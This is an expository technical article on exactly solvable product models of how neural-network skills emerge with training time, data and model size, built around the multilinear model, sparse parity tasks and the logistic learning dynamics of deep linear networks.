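# Exactly solvable product models of how skills emerge with training time, data and model size

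## Skills, sudden emergence and the parity task used to study them

As a neural network trains, some of its abilities improve steadily, while others stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. Exactly solvable product models are small mathematical models of the second pattern. They represent the strength of each skill as a product of trainable numbers, and their training equations are simple enough to solve by hand, which gives a formula for the strength of every skill at every moment. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) introduced one such model, the multilinear model, which predicts when each of several skills will appear as training time, dataset size or model size increases. They compared its predictions with the behaviour of real networks on an artificial task built from parities, which are questions about whether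 a count is even or odd.

### What emergence means

Interest in sudden skills comes largely from language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores on such an ability stay near the level of random guessing until the model reaches some threshold of scale, then rise well above chance. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then its score jumped in the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). On another test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Google's PaLM was the first model to succeed, at 540 billion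 parameters.

Those models are now of historical interest. Wei and colleagues pointed out that the thresholds were not fixed, because better training data could make an ability appear in a smaller model. They also found few compelling explanations for the jumps. Researchers still dispute how much of the suddenness comes from the way tests are scored, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

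A claim about emergence is incomplete without specifying what is growing and what the score measures, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) includes both in its definition. For the product models, the quantity that grows is training time, dataset size or parameter count. A plot against training time follows one model through one run. In a plot against dataset size, each point is a separate model trained to the end on a different number of examples. In a plot against parameter count, each point is a separate model of a different size.

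Researchers can rarely isolate the effect of training time, data or model size in language models. Wei and colleagues plotted scores mainly against training compute and left out dataset size because many model families used the same number of training examples at every size. Compute and parameter count rose roughly together in those families, so the graphs cannot separate their effects. In a small experiment, a researcher can make two of the three resources so plentiful that only the third limits learning. Nam and colleagues used a hidden layer of 1,000 units to stand in for unlimited size, up to 500,000 training steps for unlimited time, and newly generated examples at every step for unlimited data.

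Emergence here means that a skill goes from nearly absent to nearly mastered over a short range of training time, data or model size.

### Loss, gradient descent and gradient flow

Training needs a single number for how wrong a model is, and that number is the loss. The multilinear model uses the mean squared error,

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f^*(x) - f(x))^2\big],$$

where $f^*(x)$ is the correct answer for input $x$, $f(x)$ is the model's output, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over inputs. The factor of one half only tidies the derivative.

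Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeated small corrections. At each step it works out how the loss would change if a parameter $\theta$ rose slightly, and moves the parameter the other way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\theta}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ scales each correction. For example, if a model's output is a single parameter $w$ and the correct answer is always 5, the slope of the loss is $w - 5$. Starting from $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes $w$ to 0.5, the second to 0.95 and the third to about 1.36, with each correction smaller than the last because $w$ is closer to 5.

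Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. A smooth motion replaces the list of separate updates, and a differential equation describes it:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\theta}.$$

Time $t$ here counts training steps. Calculus can sometimes solve such an equation outright, whereas a long list of updates would need a computer. The equation is somewhat less realistic, because actual networks take steps of finite size and usually estimate the slope from a random batch of examples, which adds noise that the equation leaves out.

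### The multitask sparse parity task

Most of this work relies on multitask sparse parity, a task that Michaud, Liu and colleagues devised in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). In the version Nam and colleagues used for most of their experiments, each input is a string of 37 bits. The first five are control bits. Exactly one of them is 1 (a one-hot encoding), and its position identifies the skill that the example exercises. The other 32 are skill bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.

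Every skill has its own three positions among the 32 skill bits, and only the bits in those positions affect the answer. The correct output is $+S$ if they contain an even number of ones and $-S$ if the number is odd. The target scale $S$ was 5 in these experiments. Nothing in the input indicates which three bits matter for a given skill.

Suppose that skill 1 depends on positions 3, 12 and 26, and skill 2 on positions 5, 18 and 29. The same 32 skill bits can then require opposite answers:

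| Control bits | Skill bits (positions 1 to 32) | The three bits that matter | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10000 | 01101001 11010010 00111010 10100110 | 1, 1, 0 (two ones, even) | +5 |
| 01000 | 01101001 11010010 00111010 10100110 | 1, 0, 0 (one one, odd) | −5 |

Parity is a good choice for studying sudden learning because knowing only part of the rule doesn't improve accuracy. Someone who knows two of the three relevant bits still has an even chance of guessing the answer, since the third bit reverses it half the time. There are 4,960 ways to choose three positions out of 32, and only one is right for a given skill.

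The skills differ in how often they come up. The share of examples that exercise skill $k$ follows a power law,

$$p_k = A\,k^{-(\alpha+1)},$$

where $A$ is whatever constant makes the shares add up to one and $\alpha$ controls how steeply they fall. With five skills and $\alpha = 0.6$, the skill frequencies are about 0.59, 0.20, 0.10, 0.065 and 0.045. A batch of 4,000 examples therefore contains roughly 2,370 examples of the first skill and 180 of the fifth. Every skill is a parity of three bits out of 32, so all five are equally hard in themselves. If a network learns them at different times, the natural suspect is frequency.

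The original task was larger, with 500 subtasks, 100 skill bits and $\alpha = 0.4$. It also used 0 and 1 as the answers and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Nam and colleagues switched to squared error because it makes the mathematics tractable.

### Skill strength and skill loss

To follow one skill at a time, Nam and colleagues wrote each skill as a fixed function of the input. For an example with control bit $i$ and skill bits $x$, the function $g_k(i,x)$ equals $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the parity of skill $k$'s three bits, if $i = k$, and zero otherwise. The correct output for the whole task is $S$ times the sum of these functions, only one of which is non-zero for any given example.

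Skill strength is the correlation between the model's output and a skill's function:

$$R_k = \mathbb{E}_X\big[g_k(k,X)\,f(k,X)\big].$$

To estimate the skill strength, one gives the network many random examples of skill $k$, multiplies each output by the correct sign and takes the average. Nam and colleagues used 20,000 examples for each measurement. If the outputs are unrelated to the parity, the positive and negative products cancel and the strength is near zero. Unlike a correlation coefficient, the strength is not scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It reaches $S$ when the network has fully learned the skill. A network whose output always had the right sign but a size of 1 would have a skill strength of 1, a fifth of the target scale $S$.

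Skill loss, $\mathcal{L}_k$, is the mean squared error on examples of skill $k$ alone. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathcal{L}_k = \tfrac{1}{2}(S - R_k)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}_X[f(k,X)^2] - R_k^2\big).$$

The first term is the shortfall in skill strength. The second is the part of the output unrelated to the skill. It vanishes in the multilinear model because that model's output contains only skill functions. With $S = 5$, the skill loss starts near 12.5 and falls to about 3.1 by the time skill strength is halfway to its target.

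Each example exercises exactly one skill, so the total loss is an average of the skill losses weighted by frequency:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k p_k\,\mathcal{L}_k.$$

This holds for any model. In the five-skill case, mastering only the first skill reduces the total loss from 12.5 to about 5.1, while mastering only the fifth reduces it by less than 0.6.

The multilinear model has a further property that ordinary networks lack. Its output is $\sum_k R_k\,g_k$, with a separate set of parameters behind each $R_k$. On an example of skill $i$, every function except $g_i$ is zero, so the error is $(S - R_i)\,g_i$. Squaring removes the sign and leaves $(S - R_i)^2$. For a training set of $D$ examples, of which $d_k$ exercise skill $k$, the training loss is therefore

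$$\frac{1}{2D}\sum_k d_k\,(S - R_k)^2.$$

A parameter belonging to skill 3 appears only in the third term, so its gradient depends on that term alone. Skill 3 would follow the same learning curve if the other skills' strengths were frozen or if those skills were already fully learned. The solution to one equation therefore covers every skill, with only the share $d_k/D$ changing. This works because the control bits ensure that no input uses more than one skill, so the skills' functions never overlap.

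In an ordinary network, the same hidden units can serve several skills, so an update that helps skill 1 may disturb skill 4. The total loss still splits into skill losses, but the network may not learn each skill independently. Only experiments can show whether a real network nevertheless behaves as if its skills were separate.

### The quantization hypothesis

Michaud and colleagues built the parity task to illustrate their quantization hypothesis, a proposal about neural networks in general. They wanted to explain why the average loss of language models falls smoothly and predictably with scale even though particular abilities can appear abruptly. They proposed that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, each of which it either has or lacks. They called these pieces quanta, which correspond to skills in the sense used here. Under this hypothesis, a well-trained model learns the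 quanta in order of how much they reduce the loss, from most to least, and the frequencies with which the quanta are useful follow a power law.

Many small jumps add up to smooth progress. If the model has learned the $n$ most frequent skills, the remaining loss comes from the rarer ones, whose combined frequency under the power law is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. Michaud and colleagues assumed that the number of steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. The number of skills learned after $T$ steps then grows as $T^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and the loss falls as $T^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

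Results on the parity task matched the qualitative picture. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss declined smoothly. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) measured this contrast in a related parity task, where the transition in the overall loss was 22.6 times broader than the median transition of a single task.

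The timing fitted less well. Michaud and colleagues found that learning time scaled as frequency to the power −0.81, rather than the −1 they had assumed, so a skill ten times rarer took about six and a half times as long to learn. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the loss should have fallen with training steps at an exponent of about 0.29, but they measured about 0.45. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, seems to be part of the reason. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports parity experiments with many settings of the optimiser Adam, none of which reproduced the predicted exponents exactly. At the best-performing settings, the measured exponents tended to lie between the quantization prediction, $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, and a rival model's steeper prediction, $\alpha$.

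Michaud and colleagues regarded discreteness as probably their riskiest assumption, and they conceded that skills might depend on one another, although their model treats them as independent. A more important gap for the product models is that the hypothesis assumes that a skill is either present or absent, and how long it takes to learn, without deriving either from how gradient descent changes parameters. Nam and colleagues identified this missing link to training dynamics and meant their own model to supply it. In the multilinear model, the delay and the S-shaped rise both follow from the gradient-flow equation.

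### How emergence differs from grokking

Grokking is another kind of sudden improvement, and its curves can look much the same. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of arithmetic, such as division modulo 97, using half of the equations for training and the rest for testing. The network memorised the training equations with close to perfect accuracy in under a thousand steps, but took nearly a million to find a rule that was as accurate on the unseen ones.

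This gap between training and test performance defines grokking, but it is absent from emergence in the product models. The same skill strength enters both the training loss and the test loss, so at any point in training a skill is as strong on new examples as on the training examples. Nam and colleagues therefore described their model as irrelevant to grokking, despite the similar shape of the curves. Their experiments on training time also rule out the gap, because a network that receives new random examples at every step has no fixed training set to memorise.

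Usage varies, and Zhao treats grokking as the standard example of an ability that emerges with training time. This is reasonable if "emergence" covers any abrupt rise in test performance, but the narrower meaning is usually more relevant for large models. Power and colleagues found that the training and test curves moved closer together as they enlarged the dataset, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that in typical large-scale training the test curve closely follows the training curve.

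## Why a product of two parameters learns along an S-shaped curve

In the multilinear model each skill has two parameters of its own, $a$ and $b$, and its skill strength is their product, $R = ab$. Because the skills learn independently, one of them is enough to show the shape of all their learning curves. With unlimited training data, a skill of frequency $p$ contributes the following to the total loss:

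$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{p}{2}\,(S - ab)^2.$$

### How each parameter sets the other's speed

Differentiating this loss with respect to $a$ brings out a factor of $b$, and differentiating with respect to $b$ brings out a factor of $a$. Gradient flow therefore gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \eta p\, b\,(S - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = \eta p\, a\,(S - ab).$$

The factor $\eta p$ stays constant during training, and $S - ab$ is the shortfall in skill strength, which shrinks as the model learns. The remaining factor in each parameter's update is the other parameter. If $b$ is tiny, changing $a$ hardly alters the product, so the loss barely responds to $a$ and gradient descent moves $a$ very slowly. Once $b$ has grown, the same change in $a$ alters the product more, so $a$ grows faster, which in turn speeds up $b$.

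In a layered network, the larger the weights in one layer, the faster the weights in the other layers change. Weights that start small therefore grow slowly at first and then faster. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) call this the dynamical feedback principle in *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena*.

### The logistic solution

Suppose that $a$ and $b$ start out equal and positive, leaving unequal starts for the next section. Their equations are then identical, so they remain equal, and $a^2 = b^2 = R$. The product rule gives the speed of the skill strength:

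$$\frac{dR}{dt} = b\,\frac{da}{dt} + a\,\frac{db}{dt} = \eta p\,(a^2 + b^2)(S - R) = 2\eta p\,R\,(S - R).$$

The speed is proportional to the product of the strength already gained, $R$, and the strength still missing, $S - R$. It is low at the start because $R$ is small, low at the end because $S - R$ is small, and highest when $R = S/2$.

To solve the equation, put everything involving $R$ on one side and use the identity

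$$\frac{1}{R(S-R)} = \frac{1}{S}\left(\frac{1}{R} + \frac{1}{S-R}\right).$$

Integrating both sides then gives

$$\ln\frac{R(t)}{S - R(t)} = \ln\frac{R(0)}{S - R(0)} + 2\eta p S\,t.$$

The ratio of strength gained to strength missing thus grows exponentially, at the same rate from the first step to the last. Rearranging for $R$ produces the logistic curve:

$$R(t) = \frac{S}{1 + \left(\dfrac{S}{R(0)} - 1\right)e^{-2\eta p S t}}.$$

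Nam and colleagues prove this result for any starting strength between 0 and $S$. When the training set is limited, the skill's actual share of the examples, $d_k/D$, replaces $p$.

While $R$ is far below $S$, the formula reduces to $R(t) \approx R(0)\,e^{2\eta p S t}$, so $R$ grows exponentially during the plateau. The plateau looks flat on a graph because a very small number can double several times and still be very small. It only appears when $R(0)$ is small. If $R(0)$ is already above $S/2$, only the upper, flattening half of the S-shaped curve remains. *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* reports a similar effect in linear networks, where large starting weights produce exponential learning curves instead of S-shaped ones.

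### The additive model

The additive model has the same skill functions but only one parameter per skill, $w$, which is itself the skill strength. Its loss for one skill is $\frac{p}{2}(S - w)^2$, and gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \eta p\,(S - w).$$

The shortfall $S - w$ shrinks by the same proportion at every moment. Starting from $w = 0$, the solution is

$$w(t) = S\left(1 - e^{-\eta p t}\right).$$

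This curve has no plateau. The additive model's learning speed depends only on the shortfall, so it learns fastest at the start, when the shortfall is largest. The product model starts with the same shortfall, but its learning speed depends on the shortfall multiplied by $R$, which is very small at that point.

The target scale $S$ sets the skill's final value in both models. In the additive model, it has no effect on how long the skill takes to reach a given percentage of that value, but in the product model it also appears in the exponent, so a larger target is learned faster.

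Nam and colleagues used the additive model to test which of their results depended on the product. The additive model gave the same power laws for the total loss and, with suitable extensions, reproduced the emergence of skills with dataset size and model size. Only the emergence of skills with training time required the product.

### A worked example

Take $S = 1$, a starting strength of $R(0) = 0.001$ and $\eta p = 0.005$ per step. A learning rate of 0.05 and a skill frequency of 0.1 would give this value. The two formulas then produce the following skill strengths, with the additive model starting from zero:

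| Training step | Product model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.393 |
| 300 | 0.020 | 0.777 |
| 500 | 0.129 | 0.918 |
| 700 | 0.523 | 0.970 |
| 900 | 0.890 | 0.989 |
| 1,100 | 0.984 | 0.996 |

At first, skill strength grows by about 0.005 per step in the additive model and about 0.00001 in the product model, or 1/500 as much. By step 300, the product model's skill strength has grown twentyfold, but its skill loss has fallen by less than 4%.

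The time at which each model reaches a fraction $q$ of the target scale comes from rearranging its formula:

$$t_{\text{product}} = \frac{1}{2\eta p S}\left[\ln\!\left(\frac{S}{R(0)} - 1\right) + \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right], \qquad t_{\text{additive}} = \frac{1}{\eta p}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-q}.$$

The product model reaches 10%, 50% and 90% at about steps 471, 691 and 910, and the additive model at about steps 21, 139 and 461.

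With $S = 1$, both models take about 439 steps to go from 10% to 90%. The product model's takeoff looks more sudden because it follows 471 steps of almost no visible progress, and because its speed peaks in the middle of the rise, whereas the additive model is fastest at the beginning. A larger target scale shortens the product model's takeoff. At $S = 5$, the value in the parity experiments, it would last about 88 steps, while the additive model would still need 439.

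### The saddle at zero

If $a$ and $b$ both start at exactly zero, their rates of change are zero and training never begins, because changing either parameter alone leaves the product at zero and doesn't affect the loss. The loss stays at $pS^2/2$, the loss of a model that has learned nothing.

This point is a saddle, named after the shape of the loss surface around it. Expanding the loss for small $a$ and $b$ gives

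$$\mathcal{L} \approx \frac{p}{2}S^2 - pS\,ab.$$

The loss falls if the parameters move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they move away with opposite signs. With $S = 1$, the skill loss is 0.5 at zero, about 0.490 at $a = b = 0.1$ and about 0.510 at $a = 0.1$, $b = -0.1$. The loss surface around zero is therefore shaped like a mountain pass.

A model with small starting weights begins close to this saddle, where the slope is very small but not zero. The plateau lasts until the model moves away from the saddle. In the formula for $t_{\text{product}}$, that time grows with the logarithm of $S/R(0)$, so each tenfold reduction in the starting strength adds the same number of steps (about 230 in the example).

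Two-layer linear networks can pass near a series of saddles, where the network has learned some parts of the task but has not yet begun the next. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that, for very small starting weights, the time spent near each saddle also grows with the logarithm of the inverse starting size. The time taken to move to the next saddle does not grow this way.

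### When the parameters start with opposite signs

If one parameter is positive and the other negative, skill strength starts below zero. Adding and subtracting the equations for $a$ and $b$ shows what happens next:

$$\frac{d(a+b)}{dt} = \eta p\,(S-ab)(a+b), \qquad \frac{d(a-b)}{dt} = -\eta p\,(S-ab)(a-b).$$

As long as $ab$ is below $S$, the sum $a+b$ moves away from zero and the difference $a-b$ shrinks towards zero. Suppose $a$ starts at $0.05$ and $b$ at $-0.02$, with the other settings as before, so that skill strength starts at $-0.001$. After about 85 steps, $b$ becomes positive. The skill then develops as usual and reaches half strength at about step 840. If the sum had started negative, both parameters would have ended up negative, and their product would still have reached $S$.

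The one exception is when training starts with $a = -b$. The sum then stays at zero while the difference shrinks, so the parameters converge to the saddle and the model never learns the skill. A random start has essentially no chance of lying exactly on that line, but if it lies close, learning can take a long time.

In a wide network, many pairs of parameters may contribute to the same output. Nam, Lee and colleagues describe how feedback then gives an advantage to the pairs whose product already has the right sign. Those pairs grow faster as they get larger, while pairs with the wrong sign shrink more slowly as they get smaller, so the well-aligned pairs come to supply most of the output. For this to happen, the starting weights must be small relative to the target. Otherwise, the network can fit the target by changing each pair only slightly, before the feedback has had much effect.

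### Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's solution

The same equation appeared a decade before the multilinear model, in research on deep linear networks. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studied these networks, whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix of weights. The output of a two-layer network is $W^2W^1x$, so a single layer with the matrix $W^2W^1$ would compute the same function. The second layer still changes how the network learns, because it makes the output depend on a product of weights.

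*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) credits a 1998 paper by Fukumizu with an earlier exact solution of such a network, for layers whose starting weights balance each other. The solution by Saxe and colleagues covers a partly different set of starting weights and shows how long each part of the task takes to learn.

In these networks, the singular values of the input-output correlation correspond to skills. This correlation is a matrix that records how strongly each input goes with each output. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into modes, each of which links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs. The mode's singular value $s$ measures the strength of that link.

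*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) illustrates this with a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One mode separates animals from plants, and others separate the bird from the fish and the flower from the tree. The animal-plant mode has a larger singular value than the others because it accounts for more of the training data.

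The full equations for $W^1$ and $W^2$ are hard to solve because the modes can compete for the same hidden units. Saxe and colleagues therefore considered starting weights that give each mode its own direction in the hidden layer. The modes then no longer interact, and two numbers describe each of them:

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab),$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. For equal starts, the product $ab$ follows the logistic curve towards $s$, and the learning time is roughly proportional to $1/s$. The 2018 paper also gives the curve for a network with a single weight matrix, which is the additive model's exponential approach. In that network, all modes learn at the same rate whatever their singular values.

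For a skill in the multilinear model, the counterpart of $s$ is $pS$, the average over all training examples of the skill's function multiplied by the correct output. The function is non-zero on only a share $p$ of the examples, and on those the product is always $S$. The correspondence is not quite exact for the simplest linear network, where $s$ determines both how fast a mode grows and where it stops, because a rare skill in the multilinear model grows slowly but still reaches the full target scale. Saxe and colleagues also treated inputs with different variances. Substituting $p$ for the input variance and $pS$ for $s$ in their equations for that case gives exactly the equations for $a$ and $b$ at the start of this section.

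Saxe and colleagues checked the formula against simulated networks with 32 hidden units learning 32 items with 1,000 features each. The features came from a branching tree, so closely related items had similar features. The formula was a reasonable approximation for linear networks that started from small random weights, even though their modes did compete. It also roughly matched networks with a nonlinear tanh hidden layer, although they warned that this agreement probably depended on the task.

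### Should researchers solve linear models first?

Nam, Lee and colleagues argue that researchers should study the effects of layered structure before those of nonlinear activation functions such as tanh or ReLU. Layered linear models are often exactly solvable, so researchers can use them to test whether layering alone is enough to produce a phenomenon. If it is, the explanation doesn't need to involve activation functions or peculiarities of the data. One of their examples is grokking, which researchers first connected with the special nature of arithmetic datasets. Later work linked it to the size and balance of the starting weights, which layered linear models can describe.

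They acknowledge the main objection, that networks without nonlinear functions are too limited for practical use and that some phenomena may depend on those functions. They reply that nobody has yet found the limits of the linear models. Saxe and colleagues similarly wrote in 2013 that a theory of nonlinear networks was out of reach without a complete understanding of the linear case.

Some of the linear results carry over to nonlinear networks. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) finds the same logarithmic delay in deep networks with smooth activation functions when exactly two layers start with small weights. During this first escape from the saddle, though, the signals inside the network are so small that the activation functions are almost linear. The result also requires the correct output to have some linear correlation with the input.

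Parity has no such correlation, since no bit is informative on its own. Every singular value is zero, so a linear network trained on the raw bits could do no better than always output zero. The multilinear model can learn the task only because Nam and colleagues built the parity functions into it. Its plateau lasts as long as it takes to strengthen a function the model already has, whereas an ordinary network must also construct that function from the bits.

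## What sets the length of the plateau: starting size, balance and depth

The time a skill takes to reach half strength is a convenient measure of how long its plateau delays it. For two equal factors, the logistic solution gives

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln\!\big(S/R(0) - 1\big)}{2\eta p S}.$$

Skill frequency affects the delay much more than starting strength does, because starting strength appears only inside the logarithm. In the earlier worked example, halving the frequency would double the delay from 691 steps to about 1,380. Producing the same delay by changing only the starting strength would require reducing it a thousandfold, from 0.001 to 0.000001.

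### Products of more than two factors

The logarithm is peculiar to two factors. Suppose instead that skill strength is a product of $L$ parameters, $R = a_1a_2\cdots a_L$, as in a linear network with $L$ layers of one unit each. The gradient for each factor contains the product of all the others, which is $R/a_i$:

$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = \eta p\,\frac{R}{a_i}\,(S - R).$$

If every factor starts at the same positive size $w$, they all stay equal, and each is $R^{1/L}$. Adding up their contributions to the speed of $R$ gives

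$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \sum_i \frac{R}{a_i}\,\frac{da_i}{dt} = L\,\eta p\,R^{\,2-2/L}\,(S - R).$$

Saxe and colleagues derived this equation for deep linear networks in 2013. It reduces to the additive model when $L = 1$ and to the logistic equation when $L = 2$.

During the plateau, $S - R$ is close to $S$, so each factor $a$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} \approx \eta p S\,a^{L-1}.$$

With two factors, $a$ grows by a fixed percentage per step. With more than two, the percentage itself depends on $a$ and is tiny when $a$ is tiny. Integrating from $a = w$ gives

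$$\frac{1}{a^{L-2}} = \frac{1}{w^{L-2}} - (L-2)\,\eta p S\,t.$$

The right-hand side reaches zero, and $a$ would become infinite, at

$$t_{\text{plateau}} \approx \frac{w^{-(L-2)}}{(L-2)\,\eta p S} \qquad (L > 2).$$

In reality, the growth stops because $S - R$ shrinks. The estimate is still good because most of the time passes while $a$ is close to $w$. With four factors, each has grown by only 41% halfway through the plateau.

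The table gives plateau times for $S = \eta p = 1$, using $\ln(1/w)$ for two factors. The starting strength in the last column is the same for every $L$.

| Number of factors | Each factor starts at 0.1 | Each factor starts at 0.01 | Product starts at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 100 | 22 |
| 4 | 50 | 5,000 | 50 |

The exact times to half strength differ from these figures by less than one unit. How long the takeoff lasts doesn't depend on the start and hardly depends on depth. It takes about 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8 units for two, three and four factors. Extra factors therefore make learning look far more sudden, mainly by lengthening the wait before it.

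Each extra factor multiplies the plateau's length by roughly $1/w$. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) reviews a consistent result for chains of single units, where the time gradient descent takes grows exponentially with depth. The saddle at zero becomes flatter as factors are added. Near zero the loss is about $\frac{p}{2}S^2 - pS\,a_1\cdots a_L$, so its slope is proportional to the distance from zero for two factors and to the cube of that distance for four.

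### Very deep products

At the same $w$, deeper products start with a much lower skill strength. At $w = 0.01$, two factors start with a strength of $10^{-4}$ and four with $10^{-8}$. The last column of the table uses the same starting strength for every depth, and the plateau then grows much less with depth and eventually shrinks. With a starting strength of 0.0001, the estimate peaks at about 226 units near sixteen factors and falls to 85 units at a hundred. Each of those hundred factors starts at about 0.91, and small changes in all of them together move the product quickly.

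Saxe and colleagues found that, for a fixed learning rate, the learning time under gradient flow falls to zero as depth goes to infinity. Actual gradient descent can't achieve this because its steps would overshoot. The curvature of the loss at the solution is $L\,p\,S^{2-2/L}$, so the largest stable learning rate falls roughly as $1/L$. Once they lowered the learning rate to match, the learning time approached a finite limit, and the extra delay compared with a shallow network was of order $S/R(0)$.

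A finite delay can still be long. With $S = 1$ and $R(0) = 0.001$, an infinitely deep product would take about 145 times as many steps as a product of two, if each used the same fraction of its largest stable learning rate. Saxe and colleagues drew the practical lesson that training should start with larger products.

They tested the prediction by training linear networks with 3 to 100 layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Every mode started at strength 0.001, and they picked the fastest of twenty learning rates for each depth. Learning times levelled off as depth increased, and the best learning rates fell in proportion to $1/L$. With ordinary random weights, scaled to preserve the average size of a signal, learning times kept growing with depth. Multiplying many such matrices together shrinks most signals almost to nothing and greatly enlarges a few, so most modes begin with a very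 small product. Learning times stopped growing with depth when the initial weights were random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the size of every signal.

### How small a start stage-like learning requires

Starting size also affects whether skills arrive one at a time. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019) studied a model that learns several values at once, each a product of $L$ equal factors. Values with larger targets grow faster. Learning counts as stage-like if, at some moment, a faster value has almost reached its target while a slower one has barely begun to grow.

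They proved that the start must be exponentially small for two factors, but only polynomially small for three or more. The difference matters most when two targets are close together. Suppose that the faster value must reach 90% of its target before the slower one reaches 10%, and that the slower value's target is 1. Solving their equation gives the largest starting strengths that work:

| Number of factors | Faster value's target is 2 | Faster value's target is 1.1 |
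|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0007 | $4 \times 10^{-21}$ |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.00009 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.0007 |

In the right-hand column, each factor could start at 0.16 in a product of four, but would have to start below $10^{-10}$ in a product of two. Two-factor products with similar learning speeds will therefore overlap at any realistic starting size. Gissin and colleagues showed that the exponential requirement for two factors also holds for gradient descent with finite steps.

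### Unequal starts

So far the factors have started equal. If they don't, the two-factor equations still have a simple solution. Multiplying the equation for $a$ by $2a$ and the equation for $b$ by $2b$ gives the same right-hand side:

$$\frac{d(a^2)}{dt} = \frac{d(b^2)}{dt} = 2\eta p\,R\,(S - R).$$

The difference $a^2 - b^2 = C$ therefore stays constant throughout training. The speed of $R$ depends on the sum of the squares, and the identity $(a^2+b^2)^2 = (a^2-b^2)^2 + 4a^2b^2$ expresses that sum in terms of $C$ and $R$:

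$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \eta p\,(a^2+b^2)(S-R) = \eta p\,\sqrt{C^2 + 4R^2}\;(S - R).$$

With $C = 0$ this is the logistic equation. When $C \neq 0$, the square root is at least $|C|$, so learning no longer nearly stops when $R$ is small. The next table uses $S = 1$, $\eta p = 0.005$ and $R(0) = 0.001$ in every row.

| $C$ | Starting $a$ | Starting $b$ | Step at 10% of target | Step at 50% of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
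| 0 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 471 | 691 |
| 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 359 | 579 |
| 0.1 | 0.316 | 0.003 | 149 | 362 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 21 | 119 |
| 10 | 3.162 | 0.0003 | 2 | 14 |

Even $C = 0.1$ removes about two thirds of the wait before takeoff, and at $C = 1$ there is no plateau. When $|C|$ is much larger than $S$, the equation reduces to $dR/dt \approx \eta p|C|(S - R)$, which is the additive model's exponential approach with the rate multiplied by $|C|$. The larger parameter barely changes, so nearly all the learning comes from changes in the smaller one. The target scale then has no effect on the timing, as in the additive model.

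Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, derive the same equation as a simple case of a more general theory. Under gradient flow, the difference stays constant for any dataset and any loss that depends on the parameters only through their product. Larger networks have similar constants. In the attention layers of language models, one links the query and key weights and another links the value and output weights.

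### Lazy and rich training

The change from an S-shaped curve to an exponential one is an example of a more general shift from rich to lazy training. A network's internal features change substantially in rich training but hardly change in lazy training, where the network learns almost as if it were linear in its parameters. Large starting weights are the best-known cause of lazy training, but an imbalance between layers can produce it even when the network's initial output is tiny.

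*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) solves the intermediate cases exactly for two-layer linear networks with many hidden units. The solution requires the matrix version of $C$ to be a scalar $\lambda$ times the identity matrix. One common method of choosing random weights approaches this form in very wide networks. When the starting weights are aligned with the task, each mode follows the logistic curve as $\lambda$ approaches zero and an exponential curve when $\lambda$ is large, whether positive or negative. In the exponential limit, the plateau disappears and all modes are learned at the same rate, so they no longer appear in order.

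Imbalance can also slow learning down. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) solves a network with one hidden unit and several inputs, whose output is $a\,(w\cdot x)$, where $w$ is a vector of weights that may initially point in the wrong direction. If $a$ is much larger than $w$, $w$ quickly turns to the right direction and the output then approaches its target exponentially. If $w$ is much larger than $a$, the network quickly fits what it can along the initial direction, and then $w$ turns at a rate inversely proportional to the imbalance, so a larger imbalance means a longer delay.

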